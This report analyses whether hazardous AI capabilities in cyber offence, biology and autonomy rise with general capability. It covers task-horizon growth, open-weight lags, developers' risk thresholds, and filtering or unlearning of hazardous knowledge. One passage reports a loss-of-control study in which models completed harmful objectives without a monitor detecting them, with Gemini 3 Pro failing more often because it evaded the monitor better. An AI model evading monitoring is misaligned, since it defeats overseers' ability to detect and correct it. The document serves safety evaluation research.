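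The hardest suites also have the fewest results. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models, which helps explain an interval nearly eight years wide. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had already tested, partly because some were no longer available. As of its May 2026 update, METR's time-horizon page had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps limit comparisons with general capability at the frontier, where they matter most.

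### AI research and self-replication

Long software tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Much of AI research depends on judgement instead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

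If no model produces a useful design, the success rate is zero for all of them and cannot correlate with anything. A model's ECI or time horizon is therefore weak evidence of when it will be able to choose a good research direction. Models may still speed up research a great deal without that skill. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress was running at roughly twice its earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment measured that progress partly with the ECI, so it can't independently test whether research ability tracks the ECI.

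No published study appears to report a correlation between self-replication scores and the ECI, a first principal component or training compute. Some of the component skills, such as installing software on a new server, are ordinary programming and probably improve with general capability. Success at other steps depends on obstacles outside the model, such as a cloud company's identity checks. As in biology, the hardest remaining step limits the whole chain, so a model could have a high average score across the components and still be unable to replicate.

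The closest recent data come from a study of loss of control, meaning an AI system acting beyond effective human control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models 29 evaluation tasks. They scored each model on harmful motives, capability to cause harm and evading monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. Autonomy is one part of the capability score, alongside cyber skills and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

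The combined score had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 (95% interval about 0.54 to 0.95, 13 models) with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. A model failed if it completed a harmful objective without the monitor detecting it. Because both measures are of risk, the correlation does not show whether autonomy rises with general capability. Huang and colleagues also found that capability alone could not explain the differences in risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, largely because it was better at evading the monitor.

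## Which hazardous domains lead or lag?

Scores in biology, cyber offence and autonomy have all risen with general capability, but the correlations don't show which fields lead or lag. That depends on what "leading" means. Models may score higher in a field than their general index predicts, as GPT-6 Astra did at exploiting recent software flaws. Scores may jump above the field's own trend, as in cyber, where Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead. A field may also be improving faster than the others when measured in a common unit, or be the first in which models match human experts or reach a level developers consider dangerous.

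A field can lead in one of these senses and lag in another. Suppose the longest cyber task that models can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every 5 months. Suppose the longest software task takes a person eight hours, and that this length doubles every 7 months. Cyber is growing faster, but it starts three doublings behind and would need more than four years to catch up.

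### What the domain indices can show

Epoch AI's domain indices cannot show which field is improving fastest, because they all fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each index converts a model's raw ability in the field, C, like this:

domain index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The scaling can also change how large a gain looks. If raw ability rose by 2 units between those two models in one field and by 4 in another, a later gain of 1 unit in each field would add 10 points to the first index and 5 to the second.

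If GPT-5 was weak at cyber relative to its general ability, later cyber gains would look too large when measured in points. Converting a lead into months avoids this problem because it puts the lead and the trend on the same scale. But each month measures progress at that field's own pace, so a 7-month lead represents more improvement in a fast-moving field than in a slow one.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this difficulty goes beyond any one index. Even a loose test of mathematics can show which of two people is probably better at it. But showing that one field is improving twice as fast as another would require a unit that means the same thing in both.

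### Growth in task length

Human working time is the nearest thing to such a unit. METR introduced it for software, and several groups have since applied it to cyber offence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two of the institute's own estimates of the doubling time, 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

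Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Peters (2025) made an earlier, rougher estimate in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, using five cyber benchmarks and models spanning about five years.

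| Estimate | Field | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Cyber | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Software appears to be growing slightly faster than cyber, but the difference is probably within the error. When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the cyber doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range includes the software figure, even without allowing for the choice of tasks or errors in the human times. The recent cyber estimates from AISI and Lyptus also differ by a month, twice the gap between AISI's cyber and software figures. Even if the true doubling times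 were 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 for software, the ratio of software to cyber would rise by less than a quarter in a year.

Over longer periods, the studies disagree about whether cyber or software capability has grown faster. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for software since 2019. Cyber would be faster by Peters's estimate of five months, but slower by Lyptus's estimate of 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. Both cyber studies used METR's method.

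The different success rates probably don't explain the discrepancy. AISI's February estimate uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and Lyptus uses 50%. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon by a factor that depends only on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If success falls equally quickly for every model, both horizons double at the same rate. In November, AISI did find a doubling time of 8 months for both.

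The test set-up matters much more, especially for the length of the horizons. Peters estimated a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus estimated about three hours for the best models of February 2026. At Lyptus's rate of growth, the best models eight months earlier should have managed more than an hour, not 6 minutes. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed single-shot evaluation among the limitations of the first study.

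A larger token budget alone can greatly lengthen a model's horizon. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a cyber horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours in Lyptus's cyber tests and about twelve in METR's software tests. The extra tokens made nearly as large a difference for GPT-5.3 Codex, so software's apparent lead may partly reflect how the two groups ran their tests.

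AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones. Newer models benefit more from larger budgets, so results under this limit probably understate how fast cyber ability is growing. The suite also has few hard tasks left. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

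The November 2026 software estimate of 3.6 months covers newer models than any of the cyber figures, so comparing it with AISI's February estimate could make a general acceleration look like a lead in software.

None of these groups reports a similar series for laboratory biology. Working time would be a poor measure of difficulty there, since an experiment can need an hour of work and a week of waiting.

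### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models take longer to match the best closed models in cyber than in general capability, cyber capability may depend on something that ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

At first sight, open-weight models lag further behind in cyber than in general capability. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind on the ECI since January. For cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6–7 months in October, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A lack of effort is unlikely to explain the cyber gap, because Z.ai had trained that model specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

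But the four-month estimate of the general gap is uncertain. Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 ECI points, and the website Tech Jacks Solutions reports a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. These estimates in months probably differ because frontier scores rise in jumps, and they differ by as much as the supposed cyber lag.

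*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the opposite pattern when it compared GLM-5.3's predecessor with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2's general capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, but its cyber capability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before it.

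AISI tested GLM-5.2 only on cyber, and reported results separately for short tasks and simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between these models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025.

| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best since January 2026 | about 4 months |
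| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |

The last two rows suggest that task length matters more than field. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found GLM-5.2 strongest on short, bounded tasks.

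Open-weight models may therefore be unable to sustain a long plan, which would limit them in any long autonomous task. AISI says it can't tell from the results whether the cause is that weakness or a lack of hacking skill, and it treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because there are so few of them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so a comparison at equal cost might narrow the gap.

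Public benchmarks may also flatter open-weight models, and Epoch AI accepts that its general gap could be too small as a result. CAISI's scores allow a rough check, because one of its software tests, PortBench, is private. A model's odds on a test are the share it gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the last column divides GPT-5.5's odds by GLM-5.2's:

| Test | Field | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds |
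|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive | Cyber | Public | 39.3% | 70.5% | 3.7 |

GLM-5.2 trails by more on PortBench than on either cyber test, so it would seem much further behind in cyber than in software only if SWE-bench Verified were the sole software measure. This supports the idea that open models' general scores are too high, rather than that their cyber skills are unusually low. However, PortBench is only one private test, and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may also narrow the gaps between the top scores.

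Measuring by release date shortens all of these gaps. American companies often take months to release a model, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese developers use that time to keep improving theirs. This delay distorts the comparison between fields only if companies hold models back longer over cyber concerns than over others, which they may now be doing.

The evidence for biology is much thinner. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That estimate is too coarse to show whether the gap is larger in cyber or biology. Refusals also made the models harder to compare, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. CAISI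 also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

### Which thresholds came first?

Models look furthest ahead in biology and chemistry when compared with human experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In cyber, models did not begin to complete tasks that usually need ten years' experience until 2025. In autonomy, they completed hour-long software tasks a little over 40% of the time. These milestones are not equally demanding, because completing a cyber task is part of an expert's actual job, while a model can beat biologists' average score on a set of questions without being able to do their job.

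Developers' own risk thresholds give a different order, and the leader changes along the way:

| Date | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it can't rule out meaningful help with chemical, biological and similar weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5.3 Codex as "High" in cyber, its first model at that level |
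| April 2026 | Anthropic | Restricts Mythos Preview to selected partners over its cyber abilities |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Classifies GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyber |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Judges that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed its higher biological threshold |

Models reached the lower thresholds first in biology, by about seven months at OpenAI. At the higher levels, cyber capabilities are ahead. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who reported the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached that threshold.

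One explanation is that digital harm needs no physical work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A model that can do this has already completed a large part of an attack. A biological attack still requires laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from models there.

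Biological thresholds may also be harder to test. An evaluator can run an exploit on a practice computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely build a new pathogen to test a model's design. A model could therefore cross the threshold without any test showing it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that its tests would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

Difficulty in testing can also make a field look early, as it did in May 2025, when Anthropic acted because it could not rule the danger out. Poor tests can bring a decision forward or delay it, depending on what the developer thinks it has to prove.

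The need for physical work is the better explanation where the concern is novices, since they lack the laboratory skills that a model can't supply. It is weaker for novel weapons, because designing one would require expert judgement, much of it exercised at a computer, and the people attempting it would probably already have laboratory skills. For the higher biological threshold, then, the lack of a good test deserves at least as much weight, and Anthropic's decision is only modest evidence that biology is behind.

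Developers have also set harder thresholds in some domains than in others. Inventing a new kind of weapon is harder than exploiting flaws in existing software, so models could cross the cyber threshold first even if they were equally skilled in both fields. Anthropic also had a practical reason to restrict Mythos Preview: its partners could use the delay to repair their software, whereas reducing people's vulnerability to a new disease takes much longer.

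It is hard to tell whether chemistry leads or lags. AISI reports it together with biology, and Anthropic and OpenAI cover the two with shared thresholds, so a decision about one usually applies to both. The separate evidence on chemistry comes mostly from knowledge tests such as WMDP, on which the best models already have similar scores. An attacker would also need ingredients and equipment, many of them legally controlled, and a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model would help someone obtain them.

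## Can a model be strong in general and weak at hazardous tasks?

Nearly all the correlations between hazard scores and general capability come from models whose developers tried to improve many skills at once. These correlations can't show whether a developer could build a model that reasons and programs well but knows little about pathogens or can't write exploits. Whether such a model is possible depends partly on why a single component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores.

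### Two explanations for the general factor

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

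If hazardous skills depend on the same abilities as general capability, a model that is strong in general but weak at a hazardous task would be almost impossible. If the two rise together only because developers train for both, such a model would be the normal result of not training the hazardous skill. Developers would still train that skill if customers wanted it for legitimate reasons, as many do in computer security.

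A simple formula can describe both worlds:

score on skill j = B + sⱼ

In the deep world, B is the model's underlying ability and sⱼ is luck on one test. In the contingent world, B is the developer's effort across all skills and sⱼ is any extra attention to skill j. If the s terms are independent of B and of one another, and all have the same variance, the correlation between any two skills is

r = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(s))

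If the variance of B is four times that of s, r is 0.8 in both worlds. With twelve skills, the first principal component accounts for 82% of the variance in both. We therefore can't tell from a table of scores which world produced it, however large the table is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, which would be expected under either explanation.

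Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers could not have trained them for. If the scores still followed the general component, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test.

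Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. This is some evidence for the contingent explanation, because they would have less reason to buy such data if general ability were enough. However, Burnham points out that this specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks. A cleaner test is to change one part of a model's training and leave the rest alone.

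### How far Claude models depart from the common line

Claude models keep departing from the general trend in the same direction, so the departures are not only luck. The five models that score highest on Epoch AI's second principal component are all from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component gives positive weights to agent tests, such as The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which uses a computer desktop. It gives negative weights to questions about videos (−0.35) and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

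Burnham thinks Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and that this focus did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He calls the evidence for the contingent world weak because the component is barely larger than chance would produce.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found a similar pattern with a different method, comparing Claude models' domain indices with their general ECI. Most generations were better at software engineering than their general ECI predicted and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, as it was within 1 point for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

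These gaps are small compared with the differences between model generations. Claude Fable 5.1's software index was 3 points above its general ECI of 164. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so that gap equals about two and a half months of progress. Fable 5.1's general ECI was 3 points above that of Fable 5, which was released less than three months earlier. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

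A frontier model that was a year behind in one hazardous field would have an index in that field about 14 points below its general ECI. Differences in commercial emphasis have not produced gaps close to that size in mathematics or software. But Anthropic was presumably not trying to make Claude bad at mathematics, so Claude's profile is weak evidence of what deliberate suppression could achieve.

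### Removing hazardous material from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct counterexample to a fixed link between general and hazardous capability. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed mainly in whether the researchers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.

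The filter used key terms that another model had listed from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions. The strictest version dropped any document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, used in the final stage, ran such documents through a small classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

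The unfiltered model scored above 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. In the first, which had 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. The second had 868 multiple-choice questions that at least one of three other models got wrong when shown only the options. On this version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but higher than models treated with "circuit breaking", which scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text.

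Filtering did not appear to lower scores on MMLU's 53 non-biology subjects or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Two models can therefore have about the same general scores and training compute but very different hazardous knowledge.

This also shows that the correlation depends heavily on developers' choices. Suppose ten models have general scores from 1 to 10 and hazard scores that rise steadily from 30% to 75%, so the correlation is 1. If the developers of every second model filter their data and those models' hazard scores fall to 25%, the correlation drops to 0.30. The high correlations from 2024 come from models whose developers mostly had not filtered their data, or had not filtered it thoroughly.

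Newer experiments suggest that filtering training data works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which discards less of the useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

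Filtering can also remove useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of only 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful text but let more hazardous text through, and larger models may learn more from the little hazardous text that remains. Shilov and colleagues instead trained a small model to store biology in a dedicated set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. This method made training on everything else about 6% less efficient.

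### How easily can retraining restore the knowledge?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on a subject that was filtered out of its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens, and their filtered models still resisted learning the material. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps of such an attack. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. The difficulty of finding good data might, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

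Other studies found filtering much easier to undo:

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Subject removed | Retraining after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Undone after 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Undone after 0.1 million tokens |

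The lowest figure comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while the other two studies tested whether it could predict text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model. A model may recover the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it recovers precise facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that undid the filter fastest. These differences probably explain part of the gap between the figures, but the gap is too wide for any one figure to represent how resistant filtering is in general.

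Glarou and Jaggi's method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, but only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model.

Removing medical knowledge also weakened the model in biology, the subject closest to medicine. With filtering alone, its error on biology questions rose about a third as much as its error on medical questions. With suppression added, it rose about a seventh as much. The damage to other subjects was slight. A developer can thus remove a field without much general loss, but the model also gets worse at neighbouring fields, which for virology would include parts of medicine.

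### When the model can look the facts up

A low WMDP score after filtering means the model lacks the facts, but an agent with a search tool may be able to look them up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When they supplied the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

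Suppose an agent needs one fact to complete a task. It knows the fact with probability k, finds it with probability f if it doesn't know it, and can use it correctly with probability u:

chance of success = u × [k + (1 − k)f]

In an invented example where u is 70% and filtering cuts k from 80% to 25%, success without a search tool falls from 56% to about 18%. With a tool that finds the fact 90% of the time, success falls only from 69% to 65%, even though the model's score on a knowledge test falls by 55 points. If the fact is rarely written down and the search works only 20% of the time, success falls from 59% to 28%. Filtering should therefore help most where information is hard to find, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test agents.

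They reasonably add, in filtering's favour, that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may give that person little extra help. This is less reassuring when the model also does the work, as the models in ABC-Bench did when they designed DNA and programmed a robot.

### Biology

Specialised facts about pathogens and weapons look easiest to separate from general capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of training documents, so removing those documents removes most of the knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. But the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best, and some of it concerns ordinary medicine rather than hazardous knowledge.

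Working out why an experiment failed takes much of the same reasoning whether the virus is dangerous or harmless, so a filter that left in material on ordinary laboratory work would probably leave most of this practical skill intact. This conclusion rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

A comparison with only three runs gives weak evidence that long biology projects can show differences between models with similar general scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts that model at 162.1 on the company's own version of the ECI and Mythos 5 at 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The two also did about equally well on automated tests of chemistry and biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. The early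 Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work.

### Cyber offence

Opus 5 is more informative about cyber, because Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. If hacking were a separate ability, its scores should have stayed near those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They rose sharply:

| Test, without safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
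|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, nine challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

(The 61.5% given earlier for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz may be its failure rate, since it and 38.5% add up to 100%.)

Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at exploiting them. In log odds, the scale the ECI's curve uses, its scores on both the Firefox test and CyScenarioBench fall about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. AISI, whose findings the system card reproduces, judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

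These results partly support both of Burnham's explanations. General training carried over to hacking on a large scale, but two models with equal general scores still differed in exploit development. The reason for this difference is uncertain because the models may differ in much more than their cyber training.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities during training. The model improved at software engineering, while its cyber ability stayed similar to that of Opus 4.6, according to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. This result is consistent with successful suppression, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the effort contributed without an otherwise identical model trained the ordinary way. Anthropic reported that its next model, Opus 4.8, was somewhat better on most cyber tests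 when run without safeguards.

Unlearning experiments offer narrower evidence. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) greatly reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's offensive cyber questions with little effect on general knowledge or ordinary computing questions. *Reveal and Release* (2025) went further by removing a skill. It cut a model's success on one set of programming problems to zero while preserving its ability to solve mathematics problems. However, a developer would want a model to lose only its ability to write exploits and still be able to program, which is harder to achieve because writing an exploit is itself programming.

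The main argument that cyber skill is hard to separate from general capability is that it overlaps with everyday programming, and the Opus 5 results support this argument. Finding a memory error is part of ordinary debugging, so a model that can't do it would be a worse programmer. Exploit development looks easier to hold back, since most software engineers never need it.

Restricting a product is much simpler than weakening the model behind it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). The safeguards still lower Fable 5.1's score by about 5 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary command-line work. The hazardous ability remains in the parameters, so this approach offers no protection if someone steals them, and it can't work for an open-weight model.

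### Autonomy

The case that autonomy is the hardest hazardous capability to separate from general capability is mostly theoretical. To complete long tasks alone, a model has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. Customers pay for those abilities, and models don't learn them from any particular set of documents, so there is no obvious text to filter out of the training data. AI research has the same problem, since it consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments.

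The available data fit this view but don't establish it. METR's time horizons followed the ECI closely, though both draw on software tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly equal general scores and also performed similarly on Anthropic's AI research tasks. Opus 5 made a piece of low-level code 449 times faster, against 431 for Mythos 5, but its compiler passed fewer tests (80.9%, against 85.3%).

Some parts of autonomy may be easier to remove. For example, a developer could try to filter text about self-replication out of the training data, but an agent could look up much of the missing information.
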